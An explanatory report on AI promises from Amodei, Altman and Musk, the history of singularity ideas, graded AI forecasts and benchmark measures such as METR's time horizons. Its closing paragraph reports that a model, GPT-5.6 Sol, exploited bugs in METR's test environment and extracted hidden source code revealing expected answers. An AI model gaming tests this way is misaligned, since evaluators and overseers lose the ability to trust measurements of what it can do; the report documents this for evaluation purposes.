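# Will advanced AI live up to its promises, and would a singularity bring utopia or disappointment?

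## What has been promised and what would count as falling short

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most of the cognitive work people do, at least as well as they do it, though definitions vary. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), a study of the debate by two scholars of government at Georgetown University, uses the term for any AI that can match or surpass human-level intelligence across a range of tasks, while some company executives mean something much stronger. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. The heads of the leading AI companies say that such systems may be close and could bring cures for diseases, rapid growth and material plenty. Doubters expect less, or expect it much later, and some people who think such systems can be built expect a catastrophe.

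### The singularity and the intelligence explosion

The idea of machines that improve themselves beyond human ability predates the AI companies. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that outdid people at all intellectual work would also design better machines. Those machines would in turn design better ones, and Good called this runaway process an "intelligence explosion".

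A singularity is a hypothetical point after which machine-driven change becomes too fast for people to foresee or control. The mechanism most often proposed is an intelligence explosion. Fisher and Severini trace the idea to 1904, when the historian Henry Adams inferred a general law of accelerating progress from how quickly coal extraction was doubling. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, set out the modern version in a 1993 paper for NASA. He gave three mechanisms: ever faster technical progress, an intelligence explosion, and competition, since anyone who saw how much there was to gain would want to build a superintelligent machine first.

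Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who later worked at Google, proposed the best-known curve. He grants that any single technology speeds up and then levels off in an S shape. But he argues that each technology builds on earlier ones and climbs more steeply, so progress across all of them stays exponential. He puts the singularity in the mid-2040s and describes it as a fusion of human and machine intelligence. Fisher and Severini cite a count of at least nine overlapping theories called "the singularity", so two people who disagree about whether it will happen may have different events in mind.

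### Amodei: a century of biology in a decade

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made the most detailed of the current promises in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He dislikes the term AGI and writes instead of "powerful AI", a system smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields that can use a computer as a remote worker would and work alone for days or weeks at a time. It would run in millions of copies, each thinking at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. It would have no body but could direct robots and laboratory equipment. He summarizes this as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

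Amodei's central prediction is that such AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the progress in biology. A tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, and often long after the discoveries became possible. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. He infers that progress is limited more by talent than by money or the time experiments take, and that powerful AI could raise the rate of discovery at least tenfold. He is very sceptical of a full century of progress in one year, because cells and animals take time to grow and some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

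If the prediction holds, he expects reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease, a fall of 95% or more in cancer cases and deaths, prevention of Alzheimer's disease, cures for most mental illness and a human lifespan of about 150 years. He says he had no rigorous method for compiling the list. He is less sure about economics. Growth of 20% a year in the developing world is his "dream scenario", and he guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits would reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years. He sees no strong reason to think that AI favours peace or democracy.

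His timeline starts only when powerful AI exists, which in 2024 he thought could happen as early as 2026 or take much longer, and it assumes that everything goes right. He also lists limits on what extra intelligence can speed up: the pace of the physical world, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, the constraints of law and habit, and the laws of physics. He thinks these would hold powerful AI back a great deal in the short run, but that over time it would find ways around most of them, for instance by developing laboratory methods that replace slow animal experiments.

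Amodei has restated the promise twice in 2026, with changes. *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on 26 January, repeats his definition of powerful AI and says it could be as little as one to two years away. The essay is mostly about dangers, though Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than its warnings. Amodei now writes that he had earlier suggested sustained growth of 10 to 20% a year might be possible, without naming a region, but in 2024 he offered 20% only for developing countries, and as a goal. It is fairer to hold him to the original wording. He also repeats a 2025 warning that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years.

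The other change concerns medicine. In 2024 Amodei argued that drugs that work really well pass through trials quickly, and that a delay of about a year per drug was compatible with his timetable. He is more worried in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from later in 2026. He writes that a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory pipeline, and that without reform a flood of new candidates would jam it. He still expects highly effective drugs to move faster than that. But regulatory reform, previously a way to speed things up, now looks close to being a condition of the promise.

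### Altman: intelligence and energy in abundance

In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, claimed that the takeoff towards superintelligence had already started and that intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. With those two things and good governance, he wrote, people could in theory have anything else. He expected self-reinforcing loops to produce this abundance. AI would help researchers build better AI, and robots would build more robots, chip factories and data centres. As data centre construction became automated, the price of machine intelligence would fall towards the price of the electricity it uses.

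Altman gives no growth rate and no list of diseases, which makes his promise harder to check than Amodei's. He does offer some nearer markers, such as systems that can work out novel insights in 2026 and robots that do real-world tasks in 2027. He expects that people would still love their families and swim in lakes, and that the change would feel manageable from day to day. But he also says that whole classes of jobs would disappear, a remark Jackson (2025) used in the headline *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s Superintelligence Predictions Include ‘Whole Classes of Jobs’*.

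Besides good governance, he sets two conditions. Developers must first solve the alignment problem, which means getting AI systems to act reliably on what people really want over the long term. Superintelligence must then become cheap and widely available, without any one person, company or country controlling too much of it.

Altman has since qualified the promise. In August 2026 he told the podcaster David Senra that he had underestimated the inertia of the economy and of people, according to 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, he had expected a quick reshuffling of the software industry. He gave himself as an example of why this had not happened by 2026. Although he has Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, he still clicks through his email, copies and pastes, and keeps a to-do list, as he has for twenty years.

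The other qualification concerns how far AI should go. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a post of 30 November 2026, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued for building ever smarter AI while limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman added, in a message reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), that the limits could rise as confidence in safety grows. The company said it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. In 2025 Altman had written that nobody knew how far beyond human level AI could go, but that we were about to find out. By late 2026 he was treating how far it goes as a choice for society. If society chose a low limit, some of the abundance might not arrive even though the technology had not failed.

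### Musk: money loses its relevance

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, has made the largest and vaguest promise, in interviews and on conference stages. In November 2025 he guessed that "if you go out long enough" money will stop being relevant, assuming that AI and robotics keep improving (Fortune, 2025). A month later he set a stronger condition, that AI and robotics would have to be big enough to satisfy all human needs. Fortune (2025) put that less than 20 years away. By June 2026 he was also making an economic argument, summarised in Fortune (2026), that robots would produce goods and services faster than the money supply grew, prices would fall, and eventually nobody would need currency.

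That argument has a gap, because falling prices make each dollar buy more, not less useful. Money would become pointless only if nothing people wanted were scarce. Musk sometimes talks as if that were coming, and Fortune quotes him on "a future where anyone can have anything". But he told a US-Saudi investment forum that constraints such as electricity and mass would remain, according to Business Today's *Elon Musk says robots will kill jobs and cash* (2025). People would still need a way to allocate the electricity. The claim is easier to defend if it means that goods would be plentiful and work optional, which Musk also calls "universal high income". He has put the chance of such an outcome at 80%, according to Fox Business' *Musk predicts AI will create 'universal high income' and make saving money*, while also asking whether life would still have meaning if computers and robots did everything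 better.

### Four tests

All these promises conflate several things that may not happen together. A promise about AI is kept only if it passes four tests. Ability is whether the system can do what its makers claim. Adoption is whether people and firms use it for that. Output is whether they then produce more of what they wanted, such as software, houses or cures. Wellbeing is whether people's lives improve as a result, which depends partly on who gets the gains.

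Suppose an AI passes the test of ability because every program it writes works. A bank may still not use it, because its lawyers cannot agree on who is responsible for faults or because its programmers have habits like Altman's. In that case the promise fails at adoption. Now suppose the bank does use it, and that its programmers used to spend a third of the week writing code and the rest working out what to build, testing it and waiting for approval. If writing the code now takes no time, the same work takes two-thirds of a week, so the team can finish at most one and a half times as much as before. That is a real gain, but it may disappoint a buyer who has watched the AI write a week's code in a minute.

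Output can also rise without anyone being better off. Altman gives an example when he explains alignment. Social media feed algorithms, he writes, are extremely good at keeping people scrolling, and they do it by exploiting something in the brain that overrides what people want in the long run. By his account, these systems are capable, hundreds of millions of people use them, and they produce what their owners built them to produce. They still fail the last test because they don't leave their users better off.

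### Three ways to be disappointed

The simplest disappointment would be that nothing like powerful AI ever appears, because progress stalls or the systems stay too unreliable to trust with real work. Amodei's medical forecast covers the 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrives, so in a narrow sense it could not then turn out false, but most people would still feel that he had let them down.

AI might also work but bring benefits that are late or small, and whether that counts as falling short depends on what one compares them with. Fifty years of progress in ten is five times the normal pace, and a hundred years in five is twenty times. If powerful AI delivered fifty years of progress in biology in twenty, that would be two and a half times the normal pace, which would be wonderful for anyone with a disease but far short of what Amodei promised. Much of the argument about AI and growth is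 between people who compare the results with history and people who compare them with what was promised.

The last possibility is that the benefits arrive but do not satisfy people. Altman predicts that expectations will rise along with capabilities. He means this as reassurance, but if both rise together, people may not end up any more content. Amodei thinks meaning comes mostly from relationships and says he is happy to spend a day on a video game that others play far better. He worries more about how people would make a living once AI can do nearly everything cheaply, and he admits he has no clear answer.

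An outcome in which AI kills or permanently disempowers people would be a disaster, and it belongs in none of these groups. The people who fear it mostly agree with the optimists about what AI will be able to do.

### Who disagrees about what

Fisher and Severini start from that odd agreement in classifying views of AI. Their "transformationalists" believe that AGI is on the horizon and will alter society as we know it, for better or worse. Their "skeptics" share only the belief that AI cannot or will not live up to such expectations. Each camp has a strong and a weak form. Vinge and Kurzweil are strong transformationalists because they think the transformation is inevitable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom is a weak one because he thinks it is likely, provided that current trends continue and superintelligence turns out to be feasible. Amodei, who calls his forecasts guesses, seems to belong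 with Bostrom.

Fisher and Severini trace the disagreement between the camps to three questions that have less to do with engineering than one might expect: whether intelligence can exist outside biology at all, how far ahead it is sensible to predict technology, and whether technical progress follows a steady curve over the long term. The last two are closer to questions about history, and knowing how a language model works does not settle them. If Fisher and Severini are right, technical experts deserve less deference here than politicians often give them.

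On economics, a third camp accepts that AGI may come early but still expects the economy to change slowly. Its members think AI may pass the test of ability, but they doubt it will pass those of adoption and output. Amodei describes an extreme version of this view, in which better-than-human intelligence adds very little because real-world data and social factors limit the pace of progress. He credits the economist Tyler Cowen and the journalist Matt Yglesias with raising it as a serious concern, though he doubts that either fully holds it. He answers that a large group of very smart people, able to direct work in the real world, would plainly speed up progress on hundreds of scientific and even social problems.

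The milder version is harder to dismiss, and Amodei concedes that adoption will take years in some places. That is why he gave his forecast about entry-level jobs a range of one to five years. But he thinks slow diffusion, the gradual spread of a technology through firms and households, "merely" buys time. He argues that start-ups will help slow firms adopt AI, or take their customers if that fails. An economic sceptic can reply that start-ups need permits, buyers and electricity too. The two sides could agree about what a machine can do and still disagree about how many outside obstacles intelligence will overcome, and how soon. Judging by what he told Senra in August, Altman has moved somewhat towards the sceptics on timing.

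## How past predictions about AI turned out

Altman repeated an old mistake when he expected GPT-4 to reshuffle the software industry quickly. Researchers have been predicting dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, and enough of those dates have passed to compare the forecasts with what happened. Most of the forecasts concern only ability, the first of the four tests.

### Early promises and the AI winters

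In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research and later a Nobel laureate in economics, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. By 1985 they still could not, and funding had begun to fall long before then. The mathematician James Lighthill published a scathing review of the field in 1973, the British government cut its support, and American military funders became more demanding. Such periods of disillusionment and reduced funding became known as "AI winters".

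Another AI winter followed the boom in expert systems, programs that applied rules drawn from human specialists. In 1984 the computer scientist Frederick Hayes-Roth predicted in the magazine IEEE Spectrum that AI would soon replace experts in law, medicine and finance. His editor later wrote in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Ever Live Up to Its Hype?* that enthusiasm and funding collapsed not long afterwards. When the editor asked him years later how the forecast had held up, Hayes-Roth laughed and replied, "You've got a mean streak." He said that a program built for one specialised task, such as chess, does not adapt easily to another, whereas people learn to handle dozens of variables at once. That explanation is somewhat weaker now that a single language model writes both essays and software.

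### Ninety-five predictions

Simon and Hayes-Roth may be memorable rather than typical. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examines a larger sample. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute had searched the literature and collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year, using the midpoint of a range, the year someone gave a 50% chance, or the median expert's answer in a group. If someone had given a date only for partial AI or superintelligence, he used that date without adjustment.

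The predicted dates varied widely. Gaps of fifty years between predictions were common, and seven of the dates fell after 2100. However, 34 of the 95 predictions clustered at 16 to 25 years after the time of writing. The data don't show why, but the usual explanation is that predictors choose a date near enough to make their work seem important and far enough away that nobody can prove them wrong during their careers.

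Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of amateurs. That finding rests on a spreadsheet error, which Grace (2016) discovered and described in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*. Armstrong and Sotala agree that it was an error. Their data had no column for experts. They had apparently used a column that recorded how people arrived at a prediction, with "expert authority" as one possible answer. As a result, Ray Kurzweil and I. J. Good, among others, were counted as both experts and amateurs.

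Armstrong then sorted the predictors by field. Among people working specifically on AGI, 54% of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else. He called the data "incredibly sparse". These differences are also better evidence of optimism than of accuracy, because people who think AGI is close are more likely to choose to work on it.

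Readers still have good reason to distrust the experts. Armstrong and Sotala point out that people develop sound judgement when they repeat similar tasks and quickly learn whether they were right, and nobody forecasting AGI has had that experience. They add that hard work is easier to predict than insight. A studio can estimate roughly when it will finish a video game, but mathematicians seldom say when someone will solve a famous problem. Anyone who forecasts AGI by extrapolating computing power needs to show that AGI requires no new ideas, and many of the forecasts in the database skipped that step.

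The same database allowed a test of the Maes–Garreau law. In 1993 Pattie Maes of MIT listed colleagues who had publicly predicted that people would one day copy their minds into computers, and found that their predicted dates matched the years in which they would turn seventy. Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, later used anecdotal evidence to make the general claim that people predict wonderful technologies will arrive at the latest date that still falls within their own lifetimes.

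Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of these (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. This is strong evidence against the idea that people tend to predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives. It does not settle the looser suspicion that people like to predict marvels within their lifetimes, because a 30-year-old who sincerely expects AI in twenty years would also fit that pattern. AI Impacts judges in *Accuracy of AI Predictions* that the effect probably does not distort forecasts of human-level AI very much.

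### Recent claims with dates

Recent forecasters have been more precise, and some have graded their own predictions. In the table, the test of Anthropic's claim comes from *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a post by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The grades for the AI 2027 scenario come from *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), in which the AI Futures Project assessed its own scenario. Results for a survey of 421 forecasters come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, and those for a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, come from *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026). Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and frequent critic of AI hype, published a list of predictions with dates on 1 January 2018 and has graded it every New Year since.

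| Who | When | Claim | Due | Outcome as of late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rodney Brooks | January 2018 | A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Met, by his own marking: he counts large language models, though these are a form of deep learning |
| Ajeya Cotra | 2020 | AI algorithms improve by about 30% a year | Every year | Far too low; closer to 200% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | June 2024 | AGI by 2027 | 2027 | Open; of his eight main predictions, 3 on track, 1 wrong, 2 open, 2 too early to grade |
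| 421 forecasters | Around the start of 2025 | Test scores and AI company revenue | End of 2025 | Close on most tests; revenue almost double the median forecast |
| Dario Amodei | March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Missed, according to Redwood Research |
| Anthropic | March 2025 | "Powerful AI" | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Open; clearly false if not met by July 2027 |
| AI 2027 | April 2025 | AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent | 2027 | Open; slower than the scenario so far |
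| Sam Altman | June 2025 | Systems that can work out novel insights | 2026 | Met in mathematics, on a generous reading of "insight" |
| Sam Altman | June 2025 | Robots that do real-world tasks | 2027 | Not yet due |

Anthropic's claim matters most here because Amodei's medical forecast depends on it. Redwood Research's post breaks the claim into three abilities. AI would have to do AI research with virtually no human help, at least about as fast as people would. It would also have to do nearly all the remote scientific work at any given company or laboratory in most fields, and the great majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. If AI systems obviously can't do any of these at the start of July 2027, the prediction has failed.

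In late 2025, the post's author gave the claim about a 6% chance of coming true and worked out what would happen along the way if it did. Research engineers at AI companies would be working almost three times as fast because of AI by June 2026, and about five times as fast by September. By December, AI would be able to do almost all of their engineering work.

The best outside evidence on that comes from METR, a group that measures what AI systems can do. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded in November 2026 that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. But Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. METR also measured the pace of progress on well-specified tests, which is different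 from how fast an engineer works, so outsiders cannot properly judge whether the milestones have been met. Amodei's January 2026 essay also extends his window to the start of 2028.

His forecast of the share of code AI would write was precise, but even if correct, it would have revealed little about how much more programmers got done. The Redwood Research author notes that Anthropic's staff were reporting speed-ups of only 20 to 40% when AI probably already wrote most of the code they committed.

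### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how AI that writes code comes to automate AI research, leading to superintelligence by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their median dates were somewhat later. The most likely year can come before the median if the remaining probability is spread thinly over many later years. The scenario could therefore turn out too fast without contradicting what they believed.

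In February 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, compared its numerical predictions for 2025 with events and found that progress had been roughly 65% as fast as predicted. The result depends on the averaging method. Averages across categories of prediction gave 58 to 66%, while the individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The group preferred the lower figures because 7 of its 15 predictions were about computing power, which it considered less central.

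The predictions missed in both directions. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, was 74.5% in mid-2025, below the predicted 85%. AI was speeding up AI research much less than predicted, and the scenario depends on that speedup. The score there was only 17%, but one of the graders, replying to a critic at Second Thoughts, explained that this came mostly from a lower estimate of how much AI had been helping at the start.

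If progress stayed at 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, so they moved the takeoff to mid-2028 through mid-2030. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had shortened their forecasts slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, and the AI Futures Project now estimated that progress was at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace. On 10 November it published another update, with a title to the effect that the intelligence explosion would probably come in 2027 after all.

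FutureSearch, a forecasting company whose staff had thought the scenario's dates too early, describes much the same swing. Three of the scenario's authors drifted towards FutureSearch's later dates during 2025, and two of them moved back early in 2026. FutureSearch also found that, after a year, many of the scenario's specific predictions were uncomfortably close to what had happened.

The authors graded themselves, so the grade deserves some suspicion, although they published the spreadsheet behind it. A bigger problem is that the February grade covers only 2025, before the scenario becomes extraordinary. Good marks for predicting that AI would keep improving roughly as it had been are weak evidence for the later part of the scenario, in which AI does most of the research on its own successors. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that work inside OpenAI and Google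 has already fallen well behind the scenario, even though scores on well-defined tests have kept rising.

### Altman's "novel insights" and the Navier–Stokes problem

Altman never said how novel the insights of 2026 would be, or who would judge them. The best argument for counting his prediction as correct is OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September. It presents a solution to one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and nobody had known whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down. OpenAI's unreleased model found one that does, with a vortex that tightens and spins faster without limit, although the fluid's total energy stays finite.

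OpenAI first set nearly 100 AI agents to work on a related problem about the Euler equations, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. It then ran about 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours. Another model spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) estimates that computing the solution cost $6–10 million.

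As of 22 September, the mathematicians NPR had contacted believed the proof was technically correct, largely because the Lean code compiled. Successful compilation is strong evidence that the reasoning holds, but people still have to check that the statement in Lean matches the prize problem. The Clay Institute had not accepted the proof when International Business Times reported on it, and its rules require publication and a two-year wait. OpenAI says it does not plan to claim the prize.

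It is harder to say whether this was an insight. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the 166-page paper. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thinks the paper could help the field after serious rewriting. Both believe AI has a place in mathematics. If mathematicians want understanding from a proof, the system has shown its ability but has so far given them little of what they want.

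People were also already close to the answer. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic were using AI tools to look for a breakdown in the equations, and OpenAI began its effort after hearing rumours of a solution. Buckmaster thinks OpenAI knew more about the pair's approach than it has admitted. OpenAI denies using the pair's prompts or proofs, and says they were working on a related but different problem. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) treats the result as both massive and controversial, which seems fair. The dispute is more about who deserves credit than about Altman's forecast.

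### Where the doubters were wrong

Doubters' predictions are harder to score this way because they tend not to give dates. In the *Scientific American* piece, Hayes-Roth's former editor guesses that machines will never equal human intelligence, which can be proved wrong only if they someday do. But he also cites reports that core progress had stalled in some fields, and a warning that a new AI winter might follow if people saw how much AI had been oversold. He was writing shortly after the release of GPT-3, the predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, and the AI boom that followed was larger than any before it.

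Even people who expect rapid AI progress have sometimes guessed too low. Half of the 421 forecasters in Epoch AI's survey expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The survey's median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The forecasters expected a top score of 62% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, and the best system scored 82%. They were closer on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, forecasting 40% against a result of 40.7%. They guessed too high on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, forecasting 88% against a result of about 81%.

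In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, built a widely read model of when transformative AI would arrive. Its dates were too late because it underestimated how quickly algorithms would improve. A reader's comment on LessWrong, under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, quotes a retrospective on the model by Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. Cotra's estimates of spending and of the price of computing were close, but she assumed that algorithms would become 30% more efficient each year, and the real figure was about 200%. Over five years, a 30% annual gain multiplies efficiency by less than 4, while a 200% gain, which triples it every year, multiplies it by 243. Cotra had based most of her estimate on a study of progress on a single, comparatively easy task, and had said it was the number she was least sure of.

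The Forecasting Research Institute runs panels of AI experts and of forecasters with strong records. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), it reached a similar conclusion from recent test results, which it thinks show that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

Scores on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a math test designed to be very hard for AI, show how fast AI has improved. When Epoch AI released the tier in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of it. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch corrected the tier between the two results and cut it from 50 problems to 43, but these changes do not explain such a large gap.

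ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. The best score at its release in March 2026 was about 0.5%. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports two scores for Astra from the same day in September, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to the test and manages what it remembers. The 62.7% came from the standard harness that ARC Prize uses for every company's models, so it is the figure to compare with earlier scores. The 99.9% came from a harness with memory features that OpenAI had designed. A buyer might reasonably care more about the 99.9%, since customers use models with such software, but comparing it with earlier scores would exaggerate how much the model itself had improved.

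Redwood Research has also had to correct itself. Its post on Anthropic's forecast relied partly on time horizons, the length of task that AI can complete at a given success rate. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that its author had expected the horizon on easy-to-check software tasks to be about 4 times as long as on METR's standard tasks, but it now seems to be around 20 times as long. On randomly chosen work inside AI companies, however, the horizon is a half to a third as long as on METR's tasks. The author had therefore underestimated AI on tasks where a computer can check the answer, but had less reason to revise expectations for ordinary work.

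### What a track record cannot show

Many of the best-known predictions about AI cannot be judged right or wrong. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) studies five predictions closely, including John Searle's Chinese Room argument. Searle holds that a program could behave as if it understood language without understanding anything, so even a machine that behaved exactly like a human would not refute him. Altman's promise of abundance is almost as hard to judge.

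People also remember predictions selectively. They quote Simon because he was so wrong, but they rarely cite a 1970s survey by the British AI researcher Donald Michie, in which most computer scientists correctly said they did not expect human-level AI by 2014. Armstrong and Sotala's database seems to count the whole survey as one prediction. AI Impacts thinks forecasts that AI will arrive soon are more likely to enter the public record, which probably makes public statements look slightly more optimistic than the field is, by less than a decade.

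A forecast can depend more on how its terms are defined than on the evidence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. A lab could announce AGI in 2030 under one definition while most of those researchers were still waiting for it under another. Forecasters can also easily defend a failed prediction by redefining its terms afterwards.

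The forecasters are also not very independent of one another. Cotra came third in the 2025 survey, and the AI Futures Project helped write up its results. She and two *AI 2027* authors also commented on Redwood Research's post before publication. Many forecasters shortened their forecasts in the same month, after METR's report on Anthropic. They may all have been reacting to that one piece of evidence, and few of them have seen its most important data. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the changes but suspected that many people were catching up with things they should have noticed months earlier.

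Accuracy on short-term forecasts also doesn't show who is right about the longer term. In Epoch AI's survey, people who expected machines to surpass humans by 2030 did about as well on the 2025 questions as people who expected it later. Someone can predict every test score correctly and still doubt that high scores will lead to machines that replace workers.

The many failed predictions of when human-level AI would arrive are weaker evidence than they look, because such AI can arrive for the first time only once. If it arrives in 2035, every forecast of an earlier date will have been wrong, just as if it had never arrived. Simon's failed prediction is a good reason to distrust confident dates, including distant ones, but nobody can tell from it whether the next one is wrong.

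## Controlled tests of AI on real work

People who agree about next year's AI test scores can still disagree about jobs, because a benchmark leaves out much of what workers do. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a rule for scoring the answers. Designers usually pick self-contained problems with full instructions and answers a computer can check. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) points out that tasks at work often depend on other tasks and other people. The goal may change halfway through, and colleagues may disagree about whether the job went well.

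The way companies train models adds to the problem. In reinforcement learning, a model earns a reward for each successful attempt, so developers need a quick way to tell success from failure. This method has driven gains in coding and mathematics, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but it is harder to apply to tasks like choosing a new research direction. Benchmarks therefore tend to test the work that models do best.

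### METR's time horizon

METR, the group that studied the pace of development at Anthropic, reports test results as time horizons. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The model may finish them in only a few minutes.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure. METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model about six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. The curve has this form:

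P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here P is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is 50%. P is 80% when (t/h)^b is one quarter, so if b is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. The ratio is roughly the same for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, whose 50% horizon was at least 16 hours in early 2026 and whose 80% horizon Naam puts at 4 hours.

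In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord suggests that agents may fail more often at longer tasks because they have the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every equally long stretch of work. An agent that gets through three hours of work half the time would then get through any one hour about 79% of the time, because 0.79 × 0.79 × 0.79 is about 0.5. Its 80% horizon would also be about a third of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon only about a seventieth.

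The gap for Mythos Preview is wider than a third, probably because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. For example, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A buyer could work with a system like that if they could tell in advance which tasks it would fail. Many employers would care most about a 99% horizon, but METR does not publish one because measuring it would take many more tasks, including very short ones.

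### The latest values

GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a 50% horizon of about 30 seconds. Lee puts the horizon at 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Kwa and colleagues had found that it doubled about every seven months from 2019. METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

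The longest values are much less certain than the earlier ones. Until November, METR warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. Only 5 of its 228 tasks were that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR needs tasks that a model fails to find the limit of its ability, and it was running out of such tasks for the best models. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, adds that METR more often had to guess how long the longest tasks would take a person. The November update includes much longer tasks, which should help, but these capabilities "are getting harder to measure", according to its full title.

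Cheating is another difficulty. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited bugs in the test environment, and on one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Estimates of its 50% horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated such attempts. METR did not consider any of these numbers reliable.

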